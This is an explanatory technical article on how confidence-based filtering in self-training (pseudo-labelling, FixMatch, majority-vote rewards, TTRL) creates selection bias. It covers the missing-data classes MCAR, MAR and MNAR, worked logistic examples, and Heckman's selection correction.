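# Selection bias when models filter their own training data by confidence

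## How a model comes to choose its own training data

In self-filtering, a model's confidence determines which examples it trains on. The practice belongs to a family of machine-learning methods called self-training. An ordinary supervised model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs paired with the name of the object in them. Because these labels are expensive and unlabelled data is plentiful, self-training uses a partly trained model to label the unlabelled data, then trains it further on its own labels, known as pseudo-labels. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so the usual practice is to keep only those the model is confident about.

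The filter drops the cases that are hard for the model rather than a random sample, so which cases go missing is related to what the model has to learn. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias.

### One round, step by step

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the questions from several training sets, without the answers, to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. One set was GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic problems.

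The model first wrote 32 worked solutions to each question, choosing words with some randomness so that the solutions differed. One question asks what a family spends on a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees with a 20% tip. Of three sample solutions, two arrive at $108, and the third leaves out the appetizer and arrives at $96.

The pipeline next takes the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label and the share of solutions that reach it as the confidence. In the example, the pseudo-label is 108 dollars and the confidence is two in three. The pipeline then discards the solutions that end in other answers and trains the model on the rest. In a repeated version, the updated model returns to the pool and the cycle starts again.

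Huang and colleagues kept every original question, even when the vote was weak. They filtered by answer, meaning that whether a solution survived depended on the answer it gave. Confidence still affected how much each question counted, since a question with 30 agreeing solutions supplied six times as many training examples as one with five. When they also had the model invent new questions, they filtered by question, keeping only those with a highly confident answer and discarding the others along with all their solutions.

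Classical self-training uses an explicit confidence threshold. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe a loop in which a classifier learns from the labelled examples, labels the unlabelled examples on which its confidence exceeds the threshold, adds them to the training set and learns again. The loop stops when no unlabelled examples remain or none exceed the threshold. They argue that if the classifier labelled all the unlabelled examples at once, the new classifier would perform just like the old one. The threshold is hard to set because a low one lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score that a small labelled sample may have biased.

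### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Longer answers get lower products, so many methods average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Others use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn against reading either quantity as the probability that an answer is right, because a model can assign a high probability to a false sentence.

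The restaurant example uses agreement among samples as the signal of confidence. This method needs no access to the model's internal numbers, but it requires generating many answers per question and works only where a program can tell whether two answers match.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model outputs when prompted for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model a question and the answer it generated, then prompts it for a number from 0 to 100. A hybrid method called P(True) instead prompts the model to label the answer true or false, and uses the probability of the "True" token as the score.

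Researchers disagree about which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that favour each of the three, and shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement with three extra samples did. Their two models made only nine and eight errors on 100 trivia questions, so the exact figures are imprecise. For some models, a threshold on stated confidence would remove very little. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

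### Measuring confidence, and declining to answer

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right | Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 are right |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Group answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps by group size | 60 answers at 90% with 45 right, and 40 at 60% with 24 right: 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points |
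| Discrimination (AUROC) | The chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.3: three of four pairs in order, so 0.75 |
| Temperature | One number that makes all of a model's probabilities sharper (below 1) or flatter (above 1) | 70/20/10 becomes 91/7/2 at temperature 0.5 and 52/28/20 at temperature 2 |
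| Abstention | Declining because the answer is unknown or the question has none | "I don't know" to 15 of 100 questions: a rate of 15% |
| Refusal | Declining a request because it is harmful | 45 of 50 harmful requests declined: a rate of 90% |

A model can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between right and wrong answers, and the reverse is also possible. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. One that assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it overstates its accuracy by 48.5 percentage points. A filter that keeps the most confident half of the pool needs only discrimination. A filter with a fixed cut-off at 95% also needs calibration, so that the cut-off corresponds to actual accuracy.

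Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 to control how varied the sampled solutions were. Adjusting this single number can also correct poor calibration, a method called temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the calibration of neural networks can worsen while their accuracy improves, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy.

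### From pseudo-labels to test-time reinforcement learning

Self-training dates back to at least the 1960s. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) traces its use in deep learning for images to a short workshop paper, *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013). Lee trained a network on 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones. At every update, the network labelled each unlabelled image with the class to which it assigned the highest probability, and the test error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%.

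Lee used hard labels. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a hard label changes these to 100%, 0% and 0%, while a soft label keeps them. Hard labels push a model towards extreme probabilities, and in a run with 600 labelled images the average entropy on test images fell from 0.0317 to 0.0114. The hard labels, together with the network's better accuracy, can explain that drop, but filtering cannot, because Lee used no confidence threshold.

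Thresholds were already in use by then, and FixMatch made them a standard part of image classification. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, had the network classify a lightly altered image. If the top probability reached 0.95, they turned the prediction into a hard label and trained the network to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. For each unlabelled image the loss is

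1(max q ≥ τ) × H(q̂, p)

where q is the prediction on the light version, q̂ the hard label, p the prediction on the distorted version, H the usual penalty for a mismatch and τ the threshold. The first factor is 1 or 0, so an image below the threshold contributes nothing at that step. It can come back later, once the model has grown more confident about it.

Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2022. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting over sampled solutions to get better answers, and suggested that the winning solutions might serve as training data. Huang and colleagues trained a model on such solutions the same year.

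Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) used the majority vote to set a reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question of an unlabelled test set, took the majority answer as the label, and gave a reward of 1 to each answer that matched it and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded answers more likely, and the next vote used answers from the updated model. TTRL keeps every question, but its algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same question, so a question on which all samples agree has no effect and the model learns only from the contested ones. A confidence threshold instead keeps the questions with high agreement and drops the contested ones.

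Other methods skip the vote and reward confident output directly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects the formulas for these rewards, including the average token log-probability and the negative of the average token entropy. These rewards filter by degree, since every output stays in the data but training makes the confident ones more likely at the expense of the others.

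Recent systems often discard examples at both the low and high ends of the confidence scale. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a model writes its own questions. The pipeline discards a question if the model cannot reproduce its own answer in a fresh attempt, or if sampled answers agree so well that there is little left to learn. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by uncertainty, excluding some, training on others with the model's own labels and sending others to human annotators. The missing cases therefore depend on the system, and a pipeline that sends its uncertain questions to human annotators may lose few of them.

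### Filters that do not rely on confidence

Much of the evidence on filtered training comes from pipelines in which something outside the model determines which data are kept. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, contrasts majority voting with STaR, a 2022 method that keeps a worked solution if its final answer is correct. Computer code can be checked by running tests on it. He et al. call rewards from such checks external and rewards from confidence or agreement intrinsic. They also classify a model's checking of its own answers as external, though others might not.

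A confident wrong answer passes a confidence filter but fails a comparison with a correct reference answer. Both kinds of filter make hard questions scarce in the training data, though, because even with reference answers, a model that never solves a hard question produces no correct solution to keep. Experiments with reference answers can therefore show how losing hard questions affects a model, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of training on confident mistakes. Some systems combine the two filters. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool-based check to the vote because a wrong answer that wins the vote would otherwise earn the reward.

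### Why people filter

There is a good case for filtering. On the GSM8K training questions, Huang and colleagues found that the majority answer was right more often when a larger share of the solutions agreed on it. Wrong majority answers tended to have few solutions behind them, so they added little noise to the training data. After training, accuracy on the GSM8K test questions rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with voting used at test time both before and after. Scores also improved on tasks not used in training.

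Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 250 labelled images:

| Threshold | Share of unlabelled images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

These figures are from the end of training on a single split of the data, so small differences between rows may be chance. The gain from 0.25 to 0.95 is larger, and part of it arose because filtering during training made the network a better classifier. Even if every image that the 0.95 threshold removed had a wrong label, the network would mislabel at most 5.3% of the pool, against 6.4% without an effective threshold.

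The threshold only partly explains FixMatch's low error. Older pseudo-labelling, which Sohn and colleagues say also used a threshold, had an error of about 50% with 250 labels, compared with about 5% for FixMatch. When they replaced FixMatch's heavy distortion with a light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

Filtering by confidence also misses some errors. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, the extra samples all agreed with four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight. A filter based on agreement would have kept all six wrong answers, even at its strictest setting.

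TTRL raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for school students. Scores rose for most combinations of model and test, although the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The AIME score improved even though the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them failed to match the majority and rightly received 0.

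Reward accuracy can be high, like that 92%, even when the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose that of 64 answers to a question, 10 share the same wrong result, 2 are right and 52 are wrong in various other ways. The 52 correctly get 0, so 81% of the rewards are accurate, but all ten positive rewards go to wrong answers and both right answers get 0.

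## Which data go missing, and whether they go missing at random

Statisticians classify missing data in surveys and medical records by what determines whether a value is missing. The same classification applies to self-filtering, but the category depends on which missing value one considers.

### Three kinds of missingness

Let x be a question (or any other input), y its label, and s a selection indicator that equals 1 if the example reaches the training set and 0 if it does not. The chance of keeping an example, P(s = 1 | x, y), can behave in three ways:

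- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1). Every example has the same chance, as with a coin toss.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x). The chance may vary with the question, but for a given question it does not vary with the label. A pipeline that drops all long questions satisfies this condition.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** P(s = 1 | x, y) ≠ P(s = 1 | x). Even for a given question, the chance depends on the label. Income surveys have this problem if high earners are less willing to answer.

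The middle name is misleading, since data can be "missing at random" under a strict rule with no chance in it.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, introduced missing at random (MAR) to establish when an analyst may ignore why data are missing. For likelihood-based methods, which fit a model by making the observed data as probable as possible, he required the data to be MAR and the parameters behind the missingness to be "distinct" from the ones the analyst wants to learn, so that neither set constrains the other.

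Later authors have sometimes used these terms differently. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's paper did not mention MCAR, a term used in Little and Rubin's textbook. They also found two meanings of MAR. Rubin's condition applies only to the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Two statisticians once disagreed over whether a dataset with no gaps was MAR because they were using different definitions. The stricter meaning suits self-filtering, because the designers fix a rule in advance and apply it to whatever data arrive.

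Zadrozny (2004) brought the classification to machine learning in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. The version with a selection indicator for whole examples follows that paper.

### What a self-filtering pipeline leaves out

In self-training, the true label of every unlabelled question is missing even before filtering. The filter can then remove whole questions, or some of the answers that the model sampled for a question.

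In a pipeline such as FixMatch, true labels are MAR because the model computes confidence from the image and its current parameters, without access to the true label. Two images that look the same to the model get the same decision even if their true labels differ. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (Chawla and Karakoulas, 2005) describes a close parallel in credit scoring. A lender learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. If it grants loans only when a score computed solely from the application reaches a cut-off, the missing repayment records are MAR. They become MNAR when a loan officer decides by judgement, since the officer may act on impressions that bear on repayment but are not in the application.

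Selection can also be MNAR when one model filters data for another. Zadrozny notes that MAR holds only if x includes every variable that affects selection. If a large model filters full-resolution photographs and a small model trains on shrunken copies, selection depends on details missing from the small model's inputs. If those details are also related to the label, selection is MNAR for the small model.

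The sampled answers are MNAR, even though the same vote is MAR with respect to the true label. Huang and colleagues' pipeline kept the solutions ending in $108 and deleted the one ending in $96, so whether an answer went missing depended on its own value. The deleted answers may still be in the pipeline's logs, which helps anyone who wants to correct the bias, but the model trains only on the answers the pipeline kept.

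*Flow Matching with Missing Data* (2026) isolates a similar split in a controlled experiment on three correlated variables. The original gaps in the data were missing at random (MAR). To teach the model to fill them, the training procedure hid observed values and had the model restore them. A record's chance of being available for this training depended on the value being hidden, so the model learned from a skewed set of targets. The bias appeared as soon as the experimenters introduced this dependence, and disappeared when they removed it or weighted the records to offset it. The bias in the training objective was small, about 0.10% at the strongest setting, compared with less than 0.01% under either correction.

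### Filtering by question and filtering by answer

A small example shows how much depends on the type of filter. Suppose each question is a single number x with two possible labels, 0 and 1, and the true chance of label 1 is the logistic function of x:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance is 50% at x = 0, 73% at x = 1 and 95% at x = 3. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal x, so their slope is 1. Suppose also that the current model has learned this curve exactly and is therefore calibrated. Its confidence is above a cut-off of 0.9 wherever x is above about 2.2 or below about −2.2.

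A new logistic model now trains on the data that survive, with its slope free to vary. Filtering by question keeps every example outside the band from −2.2 to 2.2, whatever its label. Filtering by answer keeps an example only if the current model gives at least 0.9 to the particular label attached to it. With unlimited data, the new model learns these slopes:

| Labels used for training | No filter | Filtering by question | Filtering by answer |
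|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 1 | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Labels sampled from the model | 1 | 1 | Grows without limit |
| The model's most probable label | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At x = 3, 1,000 examples with reference labels include about 953 with label 1 and 47 with label 0. Filtering by question keeps all 1,000, so the new model trains on the right proportion of each label. Filtering by answer drops the 47, because the current model gives label 0 only a 5% chance there. After filtering by answer, every remaining example above x = 2.2 has label 1 and every one below −2.2 has label 0. Statisticians call such data separable, because one dividing point sorts them perfectly. A steeper curve then always fits better. At x = 2.2, a slope of 1 gives the remaining label a probability of 90%, a slope of 2 gives it 98.8%, and a slope of 5 gives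 it 99.998%. Nothing in the data limits the slope, so in practice it grows until training ends or a penalty stops it.

Labels sampled from the model behave like reference labels here because the model is calibrated. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) notes that exact samples from a model's own distribution produce an expected gradient of zero, so training on them without a filter does not change the model on average. If the current model were overconfident, with a slope of 2, the two rows would differ because reference labels would bring the new model's slope back to 1, while sampled labels would leave it at 2.

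Hard labels produce the runaway slope even without a confidence threshold. At x = 0.1 the true chance of label 1 is 52.5%, but the hard label is always 1, the most probable label, so the data are separable even before filtering. Soft labels avoid this because they preserve the 52.5% probability, and they give a slope of 1 with or without filtering by question. When a pipeline combines hard labels with a confidence threshold, as FixMatch does, a rise in confidence is therefore weak evidence that the threshold caused it.

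Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, give a formula that covers the reference-label and sampled-label rows. It follows from Bayes' rule:

log-odds in the kept data = true log-odds + log [ P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y = 0) ]

Filtering by question keeps both labels at the same rate, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the log-odds don't shift. Filtering by answer removes every label 0 example at x = 3, so the shift there is infinite. A milder filter that kept label 0 half as often as label 1 at x = 3 would raise the log-odds by log 2, or 0.69, and the learned probability of label 1 would go from 95.3% to 97.6%.

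The formula also covers filters without a hard cutoff. Suppose a pipeline keeps each sampled answer with a probability equal to the model's own probability for it. At x = 3, it keeps about 908 of the 953 answers with label 1 but only about 2 of the 47 with label 0, and the learned probability of label 1 rises to 99.8%. The log-odds shift by x at every point, so the slope doubles from 1 to 2. A temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect on the model's probabilities.

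Fithian and Hastie select in the opposite direction. To save computation on large, lopsided datasets, they keep each example with a probability equal to the error of a rough preliminary model. They therefore nearly always keep examples whose labels the model rated very unlikely, and seldom keep those it predicted well. At x = 3 in the example above, this would keep about 45 examples of each label. The even split misrepresents the original data, but they know the size of the shift and subtract it after fitting. This works because each label has some chance of being kept. A hard cut-off on the answer gives one label no chance, so the shift is infinite and can't be subtracted.

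### Why missing at random does not mean harmless

Filtering by question did no harm in the example, but the example assumed that the same curve holds inside the dropped band. Missing-data theory usually pairs MAR with a further assumption, overlap, which requires P(s = 1 | x) to be above zero for every x. Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic (2021), in *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean*, state the usual, stricter form, in which this probability stays above some fixed positive number. A confidence cut-off violates both forms, because a question inside the band has no chance of being in the training set.

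When overlap holds, more data can reduce the harm from skewed selection. In an experiment on a standard dataset of personal records, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. For logistic regression, the disadvantage from this skewed sample shrank as the sample grew, because older people were scarce but present. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats features as independent given the label, got worse with more of the skewed data. With a hard confidence cut-off, even a thousandfold larger pool can add no examples from the excluded band.

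The standard correction for selection bias also fails in the band. It weights each kept example by one over its chance of selection, so if one in four examples of some kind is kept, each of those counts four times. No examples in the band are kept, so the weight would be one over zero and there is nothing to apply it to.

Two possible rules for the labels show what we could miss because of the gap. Under rule A, the logistic curve holds everywhere. Under rule B, it holds outside the band, but inside the band the probabilities of the two labels are swapped.

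| x | True chance of label 1, rule A | True chance of label 1, rule B | Chance the new model learns under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| −3 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Both rules produce the same kept data, because the current model applies the same cut-off and the labels outside the band follow the same curve. The new model learns a slope of 1 in each case and extrapolates across the gap, which is correct under rule A and badly wrong under rule B. Even unlimited reference labels outside the band would not reveal the difference. A calibration test on the kept examples would not reveal it either, because the model passes under both rules. A hundred reference labels at x = 1 would distinguish the rules, since about 73 of them would equal 1 under rule A and about 27 under rule B.

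Rule B also breaks the assumption that a logistic curve can describe the truth. Zadrozny had listed logistic regression among the methods that selection on x does not affect. In *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, Fan, Davidson and colleagues argued that no method is inherently immune. Selection on x is harmless when the method can represent the true curve. Otherwise, the best available fit depends on where the examples are.

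In a hypothetical example from Fithian and Hastie, oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the fitted model allows only a single effect of oatmeal. When the model is fitted to the whole population, the estimated odds of disease are about four times higher for people who eat oatmeal than for people who don't. When it is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the estimated odds for oatmeal eaters are less than half those for other people, even after the usual correction for that sampling. Selection here depends on the label, but the estimate reverses because the model has the wrong form, which makes the result depend on the mix of cases in the sample.

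A large neural network is far more flexible than a logistic curve, so it is more likely to be able to represent the truth. But that flexibility also means that in a region with no data, its predictions depend on its architecture and training procedure. How much this matters depends on the size of the band. FixMatch left out under 2% of the CIFAR-10 images by the end of training, but a language model with a strict filter and many hard questions could lose a much larger share.

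### When the filter itself depends on luck

Agreement among samples adds an element that a fixed cut-off lacks. Suppose a model gives answer A to a certain kind of question with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. The pipeline draws eight answers and keeps the question if at least seven agree. The chance that it passes on A is

8 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4 + 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.0896 + 0.0168 = 0.106

or about 10.6%. When this happens, the observed share of A is either 7/8 or 8/8 and averages 0.89, although the model's probability for A is still 0.6. The filter has picked out lucky draws and recorded their luck as confidence.

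There is also about a 0.85% chance that at least seven answers agree on B, the less likely answer. Out of 10,000 such questions, the pipeline would keep about 1,064 with A as the pseudo-label and 85 with B, and drop the remaining 8,851. B is the pseudo-label for about 7% of the kept questions.

The next model's training labels depend on which samples the pipeline uses. If it trains on only the winning answer to each kept question, A makes up about 93% of the labels. If it trains on all eight samples, A makes up about 84%. Both are well above the model's original 60%, so the filter has made the model more certain without adding any information about which answer is right.

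The filter doesn't make the pseudo-labels more accurate either. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that A is right on 60% of these questions and B on the other 40%. For a given question, the samples are independent of which answer is right, so seven or eight identical answers do not make A more likely to be right. Among the kept questions, the pseudo-label is right about 58.5% of the time, slightly less than the 60% the pipeline would get by labelling every question A.

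The case for voting rests on pools where the model answers some questions more consistently than others. If half the questions are contested like these, and the model gives the same answer to each of the others with probability 0.95, about 94% of the easy questions pass the vote, against 11.5% of the contested ones. Nearly nine in ten of the kept questions are then easy. The vote separates the two kinds well, even though it exaggerates the agreement on the contested questions that pass. *On-Policy Self-Training* offers some practical support for this kind of sorting. Its gain over the starting model rose from 5.2 to 7.9 points when its pipeline discarded questions whose answers the model could not reproduce in a fresh attempt.

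Fewer samples are more likely to all agree by chance. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, three more samples would all match it about 22% of the time, so chance may account for some of the unanimous errors that Meyer and colleagues found with three extra samples per question.

Because selection depends partly on luck, a contested question keeps a positive chance of selection, so overlap holds where a fixed cut-off would break it. Even a question split evenly between two answers passes 7% of the time and would get a weight of about 14. This advantage fades when answers are scattered. If the most common answer has probability 0.3, the question passes the vote only about 0.13% of the time, and one that passed would need a weight near 800, too large to be reliable with ordinary amounts of data. Weighting would restore contested questions to their proper share of the training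 set, but it would not correct the selected answers within them, so A would still be on 93% of their labels.

### How semi-supervised learning came to missing-not-at-random labels

Semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together, has a literature on missing labels. The results in that literature may not apply directly to self-filtering, because the missing labels there are usually ones that people did not supply.

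Most early methods assumed MCAR, meaning that the examples to label were chosen at random. Chawla and Karakoulas were among the first to compare methods under all three mechanisms. In *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning*, Ahfock and McLachlan (2019) examined biomedical datasets that experts had labelled by hand and found that labels were more often missing where the classes were hard to tell apart. They modelled the chance of a missing label as a function of the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest near the boundary between classes.

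Experts who leave hard cases unlabelled act much like a confidence filter. Ahfock and McLachlan treat these labels as missing at random (MAR), because the chance that a label is missing depends on the entropy, which depends only on the features. But Rubin's condition of distinct parameters fails, because the parameters that place the class boundary also determine which cases the experts find hard. The pattern of missing labels therefore indicates roughly where the boundary lies. An analyst who ignores that pattern still gets valid estimates, but loses information.

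Wang, Wu and McLachlan (2026) extended the theory in *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* and measured how much information the pattern of missing labels carries. Data with some labels missing can yield more precise estimates than fully labelled data, provided that the chance of a label being missing depends on uncertainty and the analyst models that dependence. The estimates can never be more precise than those from a dataset that has every label and also records which cases an expert would have left unlabelled.

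Self-filtering does not provide this extra information. Experts hesitate where classes truly overlap, so their hesitation is evidence about the world. A filter computes its decisions from the current model's parameters, which the pipeline already has, so the list of dropped questions shows where the model is uncertain but adds nothing about the true labels. The dropped questions are also usually left out of later training, whereas both of these statistical methods keep the unlabelled cases in the analysis and learn from their features.

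Machine-learning researchers took up MNAR labels through a different problem, the uneven popularity of classes. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning*, observe that people who tag photographs online are more willing to tag a Chihuahua than a leatherback turtle. They imitated this with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, by giving some classes many labels and others very few. FixMatch amplified the imbalance. Its confidence scores averaged above 0.95 for the popular classes and below 0.05 for the rare ones, so a threshold of 0.95 admitted mostly pseudo-labels from the popular classes. (The highest of ten class probabilities cannot be below 0.1, so the lower figure presumably refers to the probability of the correct class.) The threshold also discarded many correct predictions. When the model predicted a rare class, it was nearly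 always right, even when its confidence was below the threshold.

The data in this experiment are selected twice. People first decide which images to label, which makes the current model less confident on rare classes. The confidence threshold then removes those classes from the pseudo-labelled data. Hu and colleagues address both selections by lowering the threshold for rare classes and reweighting the human labels within a doubly robust estimator.

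The human part of the selection is MNAR only where the image leaves the class uncertain, because otherwise the label has no influence separate from the image's. If a photograph unmistakably shows a turtle, the label is a function of the image, and a preference for Chihuahuas is a preference for certain images. That is MAR by the formal definition, and the harm comes from having too few turtles to learn from.

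*A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which labels are plausibly missing not at random. A university predicts students' achievement from their school grades and test scores, but records achievement only for students who have declared a major. Two students with identical scores can differ in both achievement and the decision to declare. The paper builds on the econometric tradition of Heckman, whose best-known correction adds a term called the inverse Mills ratio to the prediction equation.

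With human labels, the observed data cannot show whether the missing labels are MAR or MNAR. For any MNAR model that fits the observed data, there is a MAR model that fits them equally well and differs only in what it predicts for the missing data. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the mechanism. In *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025) assume that whether a label is missing depends only on the class. Under this assumption, the observed data determine the full distribution.

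That result does not hold when the pipeline filters by answer. In the logistic example, the pipeline keeps label 1 at x = 3 and drops it at x = −3, so whether an example is kept depends on the question and the answer together. But the designers of a self-filtering pipeline do not have to guess the mechanism, because they wrote the rule and can record everything it removes.

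## Heckman's selection model and when it fits a self-filtering model

Heckman's selection model, developed by economists in the 1970s, corrects for data missing not at random (MNAR) when something unrecorded affects both an outcome and the chance of observing it. The correction requires true outcomes for the selected cases and, in practice, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Most self-filtering pipelines lack one or both.

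### Two equations with correlated errors

The standard version comes from *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1979. One application is to married women's wages. A survey records a woman's wage only if she works, and in Heckman's account she works only if employers offer more than her time is worth to her at home. If a skill the survey doesn't record raises the wage she could earn, it also makes her more likely to work, so working women earn more than other women with the same schooling and experience could.

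The model has a selection equation and an outcome equation:

s = 1 if g(w) + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise

y = f(x) + ε, observed only if s = 1

Here x holds the variables that affect the outcome, w holds those that affect selection, and f(x) is the average outcome in the whole population, which the analyst wants to know. The errors u and ε stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman assumes that they are jointly normal, where u has standard deviation 1, ε has standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ.

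The bias follows in three steps. First, split the outcome error into a part that moves with u and a remainder v that is independent of u and averages zero, so that ε = ρσu + v. Second, note that a case enters the sample only if u is above −g(w), so the average ε among selected cases is ρσ times the average of u above that point. Third, for a normal variable that average equals φ(g(w)) / Φ(g(w)), where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left. This ratio is the inverse Mills ratio, λ. The average outcome among selected cases is therefore

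E[y | x, w, s = 1] = f(x) + ρσλ(g(w))

The second term is the selection bias. It grows as selection becomes stricter:

| Share of such cases kept | λ | Bias if ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.195 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 1.33 |

If ρ is zero, the bias disappears at every level of strictness and the data are MAR.

Heckman's main point was that an ordinary regression on the selected cases omits a variable, λ, and that analysts already knew how to think about omitted variables. Other variables can pick up the effect of the missing one. For example, having young children affects whether a woman works, so it may appear to affect wages even if employers pay mothers and other women the same.

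### Estimating the correction

The two-step estimator estimates the omitted variable, λ, and adds it to the regression. The analyst first fits a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal curve, to predict which cases enter the sample. This step uses every case, including those with no recorded outcome, and yields an estimate of λ for each selected case. The analyst then regresses the outcome on x and λ among the selected cases. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates f(x).

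The alternative is to fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. An unselected case contributes log Φ(−g(w)), the log of its chance of staying out. With e = (y − f(x)) / σ, a selected case contributes

log [φ(e) / σ] + log Φ( (g(w) + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²) )

The first part measures how well f(x) predicts the outcome, and the second is the log chance of selection given the outcome error. The joint fit is more precise if the errors are normal, but it used to be expensive. *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) cites a 1976 comparison in which the two-step estimate cost $15 of computing and the joint fit $700.

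Heckman applied the two-step method to 1,735 women, of whom 812 had worked in the previous year. The correction barely changed the wage equation. It mattered more for hours worked, where he rejected the hypothesis of no selection bias and most of the estimated effects became larger.

### Why the correction needs an instrument

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some variable in w, called an instrument, affects selection but does not directly affect the outcome.

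Suppose a bank randomly assigns identical-looking loan applications to a lenient officer, who approves 50%, and a strict one, who approves 10%. Both rely partly on impressions not recorded in the application. If every application were approved, the average profit would be $200, with ρ = 0.5 and σ = $100. The formula gives an average profit of $240 on the lenient officer's loans and $288 on the strict officer's. The analyst sees only these averages and the approval rates. Dividing the $48 difference between the averages by the 0.957 difference between the λ values gives a ρσ of about $50. Subtracting 50 × 0.798, or $40, from the lenient officer's average recovers the $200.

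With the lenient officer alone, the analyst could not tell whether the $240 was a true average of $200 plus $40 of selection bias, or a true average with no bias. Heckman's model can still produce an answer if approval rates vary with x, because λ is a curve. If f(x) is a straight line, the analyst can attribute any bend in the data to selection. But λ is nearly straight over the middle of its range. As the share kept rises from 31% to 69%, λ falls from 1.14 to 0.51 and stays within about 0.03 of a straight line.

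Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases with a true correlation of −0.7. With an instrument, the estimate was −0.54 with a standard error of 0.15. Without one, it was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.73, so the estimate was compatible with almost any correlation. They recovered the precision without an instrument by making x vary ten times as widely. Some cases were then almost certain to enter the sample. For those cases, λ is close to zero and the outcomes are unbiased.

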